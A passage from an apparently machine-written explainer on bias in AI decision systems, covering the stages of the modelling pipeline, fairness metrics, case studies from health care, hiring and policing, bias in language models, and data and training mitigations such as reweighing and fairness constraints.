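# Reducing bias in AI systems: changing the data and model or relying on human oversight

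## What is bias in an AI system, and at which points can someone act on it?

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats groups of people, or in how often it makes errors about them, that unfairly disadvantages one of the groups. It matters most where organisations use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment, or who is investigated. An organisation can address bias by changing the data the system learns from, the way it learns, or the results it produces. People can also oversee the system, usually by checking its recommendations one at a time and overruling the bad ones.

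Hiring is a standard example in research on bias in AI. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019), for instance, describes a model that uses facts about applicants, such as their grades, to predict who is a good fit for the job. Suppose an employer buys such a model to help fill some sales jobs. The model is a mathematical rule that a computer worked out from past records, and it gives each application a score. A recruiter looks at the scores and makes the shortlist. The company that built the model is the developer, and the employer that uses it to make decisions is the deployer. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) reported that employers are adopting tools of this kind throughout recruitment, and considered it an open question whether the tools can be less biased than low-tech alternatives.

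### From the job opening to the shortlist

Other people make choices that shape a score long before the recruiter sees it. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, map these choices along the pipeline, the engineers' term for the steps from a first idea to a model in daily use.

The first step is deciding whether to have a model at all. The employer's managers make that decision, and they can decide against having one. Black and colleagues found very little research on this step.

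Next, the developer's data scientists have to turn "a good salesperson" into something a computer can predict. No database records this quality directly, so they choose a recorded outcome, called the label, to stand in for it, such as first-year sales, a manager's rating, or whether the person was still there after two years. These labels will favour different people, and the employer, who knows the job, is often better placed than the developer to see how.

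Human resources staff then choose which past employees' records to include. The managers who once rated those employees have already influenced the data, perhaps without knowing it. The records may list protected characteristics, which are traits such as sex, race, nationality or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Deleting those columns does not delete the information, because other variables, called proxies, also carry it. A postal code, for example, can reveal a good deal about a person's race. Data cleaning also matters. Black and colleagues cite experiments in which dropping incomplete records, instead of filling in the gaps, made a sizable difference to how fairly the model behaved.

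Engineers then train the model, which means adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. They choose the type of model and decide which mistakes the training should penalise most. Testers decide whether to report one overall accuracy figure or separate figures for each group. Someone also sets a threshold, say 70 out of 100, above which the software recommends an applicant. The developer may supply a default, but the employer can usually change it.

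The recruiter comes in only after the system has made a recommendation, and can accept or override it as far as the employer allows. Afterwards, someone has to count who made the shortlist and compare the results across groups, such as the employer's compliance staff, an outside auditor or a regulator. If nobody does, a problem that testing missed can continue for years.

People who know the stages of the machine-learning pipeline can still struggle to find where a harm originates. Black and colleagues report a classroom exercise with 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one machine-learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, teams had half an hour to trace a real-world harm to its cause and propose a remedy. One team blamed racial disparities in child-welfare screening on a tool that recorded only three racial categories, although the researchers could see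 no way for that to produce the disparity. Students often proposed human oversight but did not explain what would follow from giving a person the final say. The exercise was short and involved only one class, so it is better evidence about beginners than about professionals, though the researchers report seeing the same difficulty among practitioners they have worked with.

### Error, unequal results and unfairness

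The word "bias" has several meanings that are easily confused. To a statistician, it means error that leans in one direction, unlike random error, which balances out on average. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start from this meaning but consider it too narrow. A model that scores every applicant ten points too low is biased in the statistician's sense, but it harms nobody if the employer interviews the twenty highest scorers.

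Anyone with a model's records can measure whether its results are unequal, for example if it recommends half the men and a fifth of the women. That difference alone does not settle whether anybody has done something wrong. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, discusses the separate question of why differences between groups should concern us, and which groups.

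Calling a difference unfair requires a judgement about which reasons for it are acceptable. *Fairness*, a chapter from a Carnegie Mellon textbook on building machine-learning systems, notes that a US bank breaks the law if it uses a customer's sex to decide on a mortgage, while a doctor who ignores a patient's sex may miss a diagnosis. In hiring, the disagreement is often about history. Someone who thinks employers should judge applicants only on their present ability will accept an unequal shortlist if the model measures ability correctly, but someone who thinks past exclusion caused the gap in experience may reject it, even if they both agree on the numbers.

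Group figures can also look fair when an individual has been treated unfairly. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of an applicant who does badly on a test because of a disability that has little to do with the job. Equal average scores across groups would not reveal this.

So bias, in the sense that matters to applicants, requires both a pattern and a reason to object to it. *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) defines bias in much the same way, as "systematic and unfair deviations" that disadvantage particular people or groups.

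### Measuring the difference

Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas for fairness between groups. Three of them come up very often, and a small invented example shows how they work. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from Group A and 100 from Group B, and the employer knows which of them would do it well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable, recommended | 10 | 4 |
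| Suitable, not recommended | 10 | 16 |
| Unsuitable, not recommended | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Demographic parity requires the model to select each group at the same rate:

P(recommended | A) = P(recommended | B)

Here the model recommends 50 of the 100 applicants in Group A and 20 of the 100 in Group B, so it fails by a wide margin. US employment agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and Group B's rate is two-fifths of Group A's.

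Equalised odds looks at mistakes instead. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it as an alternative to demographic parity. It requires that suitable people have the same chance of a recommendation in both groups, and that unsuitable people do too:

P(recommended | A, suitable) = P(recommended | B, suitable)

P(recommended | A, unsuitable) = P(recommended | B, unsuitable)

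This means the groups must have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. In hiring, a false negative is a suitable applicant whom the model does not recommend. The model misses 10 of the 50 suitable applicants in Group A (20%) and 16 of the 32 in Group B (50%). A false positive is an unsuitable applicant whom the model recommends. It recommends 10 of the 50 unsuitable applicants in Group A (20%) and 4 of the 68 in Group B (about 6%). The model meets neither condition, and both gaps favour Group A. Hardt and colleagues also offer a looser version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal false negative rates.

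Another criterion, calibration, requires that a given score mean the same chance of the outcome in every group. If we treat "recommended" and "not recommended" as two scores, this model meets this requirement. In each group, 80% of the people it recommends are suitable (40 of 50 in one and 16 of 20 in the other), as are 20% of those it does not recommend.

The employer can therefore say that a recommendation means the same thing whoever receives it, but a rejected applicant from Group B would also be right that good candidates from that group were two and a half times as likely to be passed over. The groups have different base rates, meaning the share of people who have the outcome in question. Here, 50% of Group A and 32% of Group B are suitable. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof, published the same year, that a score calibrated within each group will not generally satisfy equalised odds.

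The employer could equalise the selection rates by picking another 30 people from Group B at random among those the model turned down. On average, 6 of them would be suitable and 24 would not. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 50%, but the false positive rate in Group B would rise from about 6% to 41%. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because it allows a decision-maker to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

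One practical strength of demographic parity is that it needs no label. Equalised odds relies on the label "suitable" being accurate, and in practice "suitable" might mean "rated highly by a past manager". If managers underrated people from Group B, the true number of suitable applicants is higher than 32 and the calculation is wrong. The employer also never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed, which makes false negatives hard to count once a system is in use.

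### What people can change, and what they can oversee

A pipeline intervention is any change to the problem definition, data, training or outputs of a model. Much of the technical literature sorts methods by where they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving more weight to the records of successful employees from Group B. In-processing changes the training procedure, for example by adding a penalty when error rates differ between groups. Post-processing changes only the model's outputs, for example by setting a lower threshold for Group B. Replacing a bad label with a better one is also a pipeline intervention, but it does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) explain in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* that an organisation's options depend on what it can access. An employer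 that bought its model may have neither the training data nor the training code, so post-processing may be its only option.

Human oversight can also mean either case review or institutional oversight. In case review, a person sees individual recommendations and can accept or override them, as the recruiter does. In institutional oversight, an organisation or outside body decides whether a system may be used at all and monitors its results in aggregate. The distinction comes from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which uses "human oversight" only for case review. Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human checks on it work. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

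The two forms of oversight reveal different things. A recruiter who reads applications one by one will not see a false negative rate of 50%, because no single file contains it. An auditor could quickly find that rate in the table above, but would not know whether the applicant in file 112 had a good explanation for a two-year gap.

### The two positions

One argument for working on the pipeline is that a flawed model repeats the same error for every applicant at every employer that buys it, while a prejudiced recruiter harms only the applicants that recruiter reviews. This repetition also makes the flaw easier to find. A tester can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the score changes. The tester can do this ten thousand times overnight, which nobody can do with a recruiter. Once engineers find the cause, one correction applies to every later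 applicant, and they can measure whether it worked.

Black and colleagues hold this view on the condition that the correction addresses the cause of the bias. Forcing a finished model to satisfy a fairness formula may hide the problem, and they cite evidence that it can even widen the gap it was meant to close. Hardt and colleagues add that requiring a model to be equally accurate for everyone gives the decision-maker a reason to collect better data, because the decision-maker then bears the loss from predicting badly for one group.

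The argument for oversight starts from what a score leaves out. *Fairness* describes a graduate admissions model that relies on letters of recommendation. It works well for letters by people who know the American conventions and badly for letters from countries where writers express support differently. A reader who knows those countries' conventions can allow for them, but the model has no means of detecting that the same wording now means something else. Green argues more generally, with public officials in mind, that rules bring consistency, but policies have vague and conflicting goals that somebody has to balance in circumstances nobody foresaw. Choosing between calibration and equalised odds is one such decision, and more training data can't settle it. Somebody also has to answer for the outcome, and an applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons and challenge them.

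But blame can fall on the wrong people. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green argues that the people who chose the system bore more of the responsibility, and that having a human in the loop gave them someone to blame. Green accepts the argument for discretion but still thinks human review of individual cases is a poor safeguard. Schwartz and colleagues are also wary, because much human bias is unconscious and being aware of it does not bring it under control.

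Much of the dispute depends on how much discretion a decision needs. This ranges from almost none, when checking that a delivery driver has a licence, to a lot, when deciding whether a career break should count against someone.

People do the work in both approaches, so "humans versus algorithms" describes them poorly. Setting a separate threshold for Group B is post-processing that takes minutes to code, but somebody at the employer or the developer has to make and defend the policy choice to do it. Hashky and Ragan reviewed 100 papers from 2018 to 2024, each proposing a way to reduce bias, and concluded that humans are always involved. Some 97% of the proposals needed work from AI practitioners such as data scientists and engineers, 16% needed policymakers, and 9% needed the annotators who label data. Domain experts had a role in 5%, and end users, such as our recruiter, in 4%.

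Those figures describe only part of the research. The review covered seven conferences and left out most work on human cognitive biases, and people's roles often had to be inferred because the papers did not state them. Even so, the papers lean strongly towards technical work, with 72 of the 100 proposing algorithmic solutions. Of these, 19 used pre-processing, 48 in-processing and 11 post-processing, with some overlap.

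Hashky and Ragan also grade how deeply people are involved. An engineer who rebalances a dataset once counts as "low" involvement, while a reviewer who keeps checking and overriding decisions counts as "high". These grades fairly describe the hours people put in but are misleading about their power, since the engineer's one afternoon of work affects every applicant and each override affects only one. It is more useful to separate the two approaches by whether a person is changing a rule that applies to everybody or making an exception in a single case. By that test, institutional oversight is closer to the pipeline than its name suggests, because an auditor who finds a gap will usually want the model changed or withdrawn.

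The review provides little evidence about which approach works better in practice, because only two of its 100 papers tested their proposals in a real workplace.

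## How does societal prejudice get into a model?

A remedy for bias has to address its cause, and the same unequal results can have different causes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical colleagues. One is building a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's because it was trained on too few photographs of women. When she collects more, the gap shrinks. Her co-worker has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, based on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it seldom picks women. Adding more women's records doesn't help, because the raters undervalued women and the new records contain the same kind of rating.

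Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) distinguishes three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias comes from society's institutions and attitudes, technical bias comes from the limits of the design, and emergent bias appears only once people use the system. Suresh and Guttag's later scheme has more categories, which follow a model from the world its data describe to how people use its predictions.

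Prejudice can enter a model even if every record is accurate. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts, but Google changed its results to show more women. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and think the people it affects should have a say in whether to correct for it. Lending raises the same problem with more at stake. In a 2020 *Nature* article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out that employers who won't hire disabled people make it harder for them to pay back a loan. A model trained on accurate repayment records could therefore still reflect the employers' prejudice.

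### Choosing what to predict

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software picks out the patients likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the scores and inner workings of one widely used tool, which outside researchers rarely get. They also had the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

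The tool's manufacturer used the cost of a patient's care over the following year as a proxy for health need. This was reasonable because sick people cost more, insurers record what they spend, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. Using cost was also normal practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

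The model did not use race, and its score was calibrated for cost, which it predicted about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score, so the score was not calibrated for illness. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

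The two findings are connected because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insurance does not remove barriers such as getting to a clinic or finding childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system, which has historical causes, and to doctors' attitudes. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, in which those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. More of the spending on Black patients also went to emergency visits and dialysis, and less to surgery and specialists. In the model's data, these differences appeared as lower costs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the costs understated how sick Black patients were.

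To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation relied on data about how sick each patient turned out to be, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions. So the researchers also trained three models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions would be less useful to a hospital trying to control spending, because the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for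 those the cost model ranked highest.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer then ran its own check on national data from more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. It worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths. NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains that the bias was measured as the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with white patients at the same score. The result is impressive for a change to one variable, but it concerns scores, and a better score helps a patient only if it leads to a place in the programme.

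The new label may also have a weakness. Suresh and Guttag note that doctors more often misdiagnose women, or fail to diagnose them, when a condition's symptoms include self-reported pain. Diagnoses are therefore an imperfect record of who has a condition. A patient who can't get to a doctor may have few diagnoses as well as a low bill.

Doctors had a chance to correct the original scores. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who saw information from their records and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so doctors are not responsible for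 the whole shortfall. A doctor, like a recruiter reading one file at a time, could not see the pattern across patients.

### Who is in the data, and what the records say about them

Even with a sensible label, a model can only learn from the people in its data. ImageNet is a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs for training image-recognition models. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it were worse at recognising some things, including bridegrooms, in pictures from countries such as Pakistan and India. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced, because collectors take the data that is easiest to get. For example, a company that gathers data through a smartphone app will miss many older and poorer people.

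Even a sample that matches the population exactly can contain too little data about a small group. If a group makes up 5% of a workforce, an employer with 2,000 past records has 100 from that group. That may be too few for a model to learn how, for instance, a career break relates to later performance in that group.

Prejudice can also enter a model through the way data is measured. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a factory that watches one group of workers more closely than another. It will record more mistakes by that group even if everyone works equally well. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, had a similar problem. Its inputs included the defendant's earlier arrests and the arrests of friends and family. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same behaviour leads to more arrests there. Suresh and Guttag count this among the reasons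 the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. It also makes the tool hard to check, because the usual evidence that someone reoffended is another arrest.

They express the difference between sampling and measurement with two functions. One, *s*, selects the people whose records go into the data. The other, *t*, turns the truth about each person into what the record shows:

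recorded label = t(true label)

As a dataset grows, random rating errors largely average out, but errors that consistently go against one group do not. Suppose half the women in a job perform well, but managers rate only 35% of all the women as good. A hundred of their records will contain about 35 good ratings, and ten thousand will contain about 3,500. The larger dataset gives the model a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, 35% instead of 50%.

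Past human decisions are risky to use as labels, and hiring data is full of them. In 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that an experimental Amazon recruiting tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Its models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Engineers neutralised the particular terms they found but could not rule out that the models would use others, and Amazon abandoned the project.

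The word "women's" was an easy proxy to spot, but most are harder. For example, a parole model might leave out ethnicity but keep the number of previous offences. Kusner and Loftus argue that this number, though it seems obviously relevant, reflects biased policing and plea bargaining, in which people plead guilty for a lighter sentence. Developers who remove every variable of this kind may have none left. Kusner and Loftus suggest drawing a causal diagram of which factors influence which, so that developers can ask whether the prediction would have changed if the person had belonged to another group. However, many diagrams can fit the same data, and choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge. If ethnicity influences nearly everything in the diagram, Kusner and Loftus take this as a sign that the institution needs reform and that an algorithm would only cover up the problem.

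### One model and one test for everybody

So far the trouble has been in the data. Developers can also introduce bias by assuming that the data mean the same thing for everyone. Doctors use a blood test called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes, and Suresh and Guttag cite research suggesting that its levels differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. A model that predicts complications from one formula for all patients will either fit the largest group or settle on a compromise that suits nobody. Equal numbers from each group would not solve this. Nor would deleting ethnicity from the data, because the model would then have no way of learning that the same reading calls for different interpretations. (The HbA1c test was also one of the measures of illness in the health-care study, but the gap appeared in blood pressure and other measures as well.)

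Testing often misses such failures because the test data have the same gaps as the training data. Suresh and Guttag report that Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis products did drastically worse on women with dark skin. These women appeared in only 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common test sets. A product could have got all of their faces wrong on IJB-A and still scored 95.6% overall. Other researchers have since tested products on more balanced sets of faces, which gives developers a reason to care about the result.

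### When a model shapes its own data

A model that passes its tests can still become biased in use, because its predictions affect what people record next. For example, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a predictive policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and found that it would have concentrated police in neighbourhoods they already patrolled heavily, although drug use was probably spread much more evenly. Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) how police can keep returning to the same places whatever the true crime rate.

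An invented city with two districts, North and South, shows how the loop works. Both districts have the same amount of crime, but police used to patrol North more, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in South. Each of the city's ten patrols records five offences a month wherever it goes. Software ranks the districts by recorded crime, and the police send eight patrols to the higher-ranked district and two to the other. In the first month they record 40 offences in North and 10 in South. These go into the data, and the software ranks North first again.

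| | Records in North | Records in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 month | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| After 6 months | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| After 12 months | 540 | 160 | 77% |

Every offence in the table really happened. The forecast looks accurate because each month the police find more crime in the district the software ranked first. North's share would eventually approach 80%, the same as its share of the patrols.

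How bad this gets depends on how the police use the ranking. If they had divided the patrols in proportion to the records, six and four, they would have recorded 30 and 20 offences a month. The split would have stayed at 60 to 40, so the old error would have persisted without growing. Reports from residents help because they do not depend on where the patrols are. With 20 reports a month from each district, North's share under the eight-and-two rule would level off at about 67%. If the city keeps a record of where the patrols went, it can also divide the offences they record in each district by the number of patrols there. The result is five in both districts, which reveals the mistake.

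The same problem can arise in hiring if an employer retrains a model only on the people the model recommended, because the new data can't be used to check whether it was wrong about everyone else.

People can also use a model for a purpose its developers never tested. Suresh and Guttag give the example of courts that use a score built to predict future crime when they decide how long a sentence should be. A defendant can be likely to reoffend without deserving more years in prison, so even an accurate score may be the wrong basis for the decision.

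### How prejudice enters a language model

A large language model is trained in several rounds, and prejudice can enter during each one. In the first round, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) tested 56 models from 13 families by having them complete sentences about an ingroup ("us") and an outgroup ("them"), then comparing how often the endings were positive or negative. In a second study, the researchers examined the cause and concluded that models can absorb biases from their training text.

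Developers filter spam, obscenity and bad writing out of web text before training a language model on it, often with a list of banned words or a small model trained to recognise good text. A list that removes every page with a sexual term may also remove health advice for gay readers. A filter that uses encyclopaedia articles as its standard may remove a lot of writing in dialect. The language model then learns about gay people and dialect speakers mainly from what others write about them.

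After that, developers pay people to label examples, such as which comments are abusive. Hashky and Ragan list annotators' judgements among the things that can skew a dataset. An annotator who does not know a dialect may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, and a model that learns from such labels will treat the dialect's speakers as ruder than they are. Developers can also use the same labels to filter the next model's training text, so one annotator's mistake can affect both models.

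Preference ratings come last. Raters compare two answers and choose the better one, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that raters would choose. This can turn a majority preference into a near-rule. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one style of answer and 30% prefer another. A model that matched these proportions would use the second style 30% of the time, but a model trained to favour the likely winner may hardly use it. If the 30% come mostly from one group, their preference largely disappears from the model's answers, even though no rater did anything unfair.

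### Does bias have to come from biased data?

People often sum this up as "bias in, bias out". The slogan fits the Amazon tool fairly well but the health-care case less well, since the cost records were accurate and the fault lay in what the manufacturer used them for. A recent experiment is a harder test of the slogan because it gave language models no group differences to learn.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, asked models to play a hiring consultant in a fictional city. There are four groups of residents, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds a job comes up, one person from each group applies, and the model picks one and learns whether the hire worked out. The 20 occupations fall into four types according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them, so doctors are in one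 type, lawyers in another, childcare aides in a third and janitors in the last. The model's instructions are to make as many good hires as possible. They do not mention that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

The researchers measured how far each model sorted groups into types of job with a stratification index (SI). It uses entropy, which is higher the more evenly something is spread:

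SI = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs across the four types

A group's entropy is 2 if its jobs are spread evenly over the four types and 0 if they are all of one type. The index therefore runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (each group does only one type of job). Random hiring scores about 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even.

Human players in an earlier version of the game scored 0.84, while the leading models in the experiment averaged 1.39 and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. When a Tufa does well as a doctor, the model hires another Tufa for the next similar job. Since nine in ten hires succeed, it seldom has a reason to try anyone else.

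The models seem to have formed their preferences during the game, not from a hidden association with the invented names. Such an association should have put the same group in the same jobs each time, but in most cases the pairings varied between runs about as much as they did with human players. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception when it answered without reasoning first. Its pairings were more consistent, so some of its sorting may have been a fixed habit, perhaps a reaction to the order of the names.

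A Weki who is only ever offered work as a janitor loses something, even if the model's choices were arguably not a mistake. Every applicant had the same chance of success, so any way of choosing would produce 36 good hires out of 40 on average. Nobody had asked the model to share out the jobs, and a real employer might not ask either. When Wu and colleagues added a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model picked the same group for the same type of job, almost all the models sorted applicants by group less than random hiring would. Asking them to be fair reduced the sorting much less. The bonus can lower the number of good hires if groups really do differ in their success rates, for example because of unequal education.

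The applicants also differed only in their group, so the models had no other information to use. When the researchers added each person's age and education in a version about resettling refugees, the average index fell by 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Most models assigned people almost at random once they had age or education, but Gemini and Claude stayed at an index of around 0.6. Real applications contain far more information, so the effect in an actual hiring system could be much smaller.

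Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors, even though they scored better on BBQ, a standard test for familiar stereotypes. A developer who relied on that test would have thought the problem was shrinking. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and those now in use may behave differently, but a test for prejudices that already exist in society still can't detect a new one that a model forms from a dozen hires.

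The bias may still have come from the training data, as a general human habit of judging people by their group. The experiment can't rule this out, but the slogan would then be less useful, because there would be no particular set of prejudiced records to remove. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found another way bias can enter a model, which cleaning the data might not prevent. They gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of how other people had behaved, in cases where the behaviour clearly revealed nothing about what those people wanted. The models still imitated the behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that a scientific paper describing a human bias can lead a model to reproduce it. Their experiments tested economic choices, not prejudice against groups, so it is uncertain how far this applies to race or sex.

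### Who can see the problem?

The developer is best placed to examine the data and the tests. If it knows which group people belong to, it can count how many from each group are in the training set, compare error rates and check whether one formula fits everyone. It also knows what the label is, but not always whether the label is a good one. The people who built the health-care tool knew that it predicted cost, but discovering that patients with the same costs were not equally ill took someone with scores, bills and laboratory results for the same patients.

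The deployer sees what happens once the model is in use. A police force knows where it sent its patrols, and an employer knows whether recruiters treat a score of 70 as a suggestion or a cut-off. An employer may also know that managers in one branch gave everybody low ratings for years, which the developer could not work out from the statistics in its files.

Applicants and patients often know why records about them are misleading. For example, a patient who skipped appointments because she couldn't get time off work knows that her low medical bill does not mean she was well. But she is unlikely to know that a model used the bill, or that thousands of others have the same problem.

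*Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) describes research by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues on employers that buy screening software from the same few vendors. The researchers found that the same applicants can be rejected repeatedly, with clear racial disparities. Each employer sees only its own shortlist, so none can see this pattern. An applicant rejected by eleven employers can't tell whether eleven recruiters read the application or one vendor's model scored it eleven times.

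## What can be changed in the data, training and outputs of a predictive model?

The simplest way to stop a model from using people's sex is to delete the column that records it. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) tried this on a standard dataset of 48,842 people's census records, used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions, predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by 16.48 percentage points. When they removed the column for sex and retrained the tree, the gap was 16.65 points.

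The tree could still use plenty of proxies for sex in the remaining columns, including marital status, occupation and each person's place in the family, such as "husband" or "wife".

Deleting the sex column sometimes helps. When models were trained on Dutch census data to predict who had a prestigious job, it cut the gap from 34.91 points to 17.92. Developers can also delete the columns most closely related to sex, but these often contain other useful information. Occupation, for example, is related to a person's sex but is also very useful for predicting their pay. Kamiran and Calders found that deleting related columns reduced both the gap and accuracy, and that almost all the other methods they tried gave a better combination of the two.

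Deletion also makes the problem harder to measure, because nobody can compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work on or around discrimination testing at US lenders. They found that lenders are nervous about collecting data on race, so they commonly estimate it from surnames and addresses.

### Reweighing the training data

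Suppose an employer has records of 50 men and 50 women, and past managers rated 30 of the men and 10 of the women as good hires. A model trained on these records will learn to prefer men. Reweighing, a pre-processing method that Kamiran and Calders describe, leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The weight for each combination of sex and rating is the share of records it would have if ratings were unrelated to sex, divided by its actual share. Half of these people are women and 40% of all the ratings are good, so we would expect well-rated women to make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They make up only 10%, so each of them gets a weight of 2.

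| | Records | Expected | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, good rating | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, poor rating | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women, good rating | 10 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Women, poor rating | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 30 |

Before reweighing, 60% of the men and 20% of the women had good ratings. After reweighing, the weighted share is 40% (20 out of 50) for both groups. During training, a mistake about a well-rated woman now counts as two ordinary mistakes, while a mistake about a well-rated man counts as two-thirds of an ordinary mistake.

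If a training method can't use weights, the developer can duplicate some records and drop others until the totals match. A more drastic option, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes the labels. In this example, it would change ten women's ratings from poor to good and ten men's from good to poor, starting with the people whose scores from a preliminary model are closest to the cutoff between the two ratings.

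On the census data, resampling that concentrates on borderline cases reduced the decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Reweighing kept accuracy high but offered a somewhat worse overall trade-off than massaging.

All these methods balance the labels in the training data, but the predictions can still be unbalanced because a model can learn differences between the groups from other columns. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on pre-processed data often remained substantially unfair. Reweighing also assumes that the original difference in ratings was wrong or irrelevant. If the managers rated everyone correctly, the model learns a false pattern from the reweighted data.

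### Adding a fairness constraint to training

Reweighing fixes the weights before training starts and does not check what the model does with them. An in-processing method measures the gap while the model is still learning. Agarwal and colleagues start from the usual aim of training, which is to make as few wrong predictions as possible, and add a limit on how differently the model may treat the groups. A simplified version for two groups is:

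minimise error(h) subject to gap(h) ≤ c

Here *h* is the model, the gap is the difference between the groups' selection rates, and *c* is the largest gap the developer will accept. The method then combines the error and the limit into one quantity:

L = error(h) + λ × (gap(h) − c)

The multiplier, λ, sets how heavily a model is penalised for exceeding the limit. For example, a developer who will accept a gap of 5 points might have two candidate models. One makes errors on 15% of cases and has a gap of 20 points. The other makes errors on 17% and has a gap of 4 points. If λ is 0, only the error rate counts, so the developer chooses the first model. If λ is 0.2, the first model scores 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.18 and the second scores 0.17 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.168, so the developer chooses the second because lower is better. The choice changes when λ passes 0.125, because the second model gives up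 an eighth of a point of accuracy for each point by which it reduces the gap.

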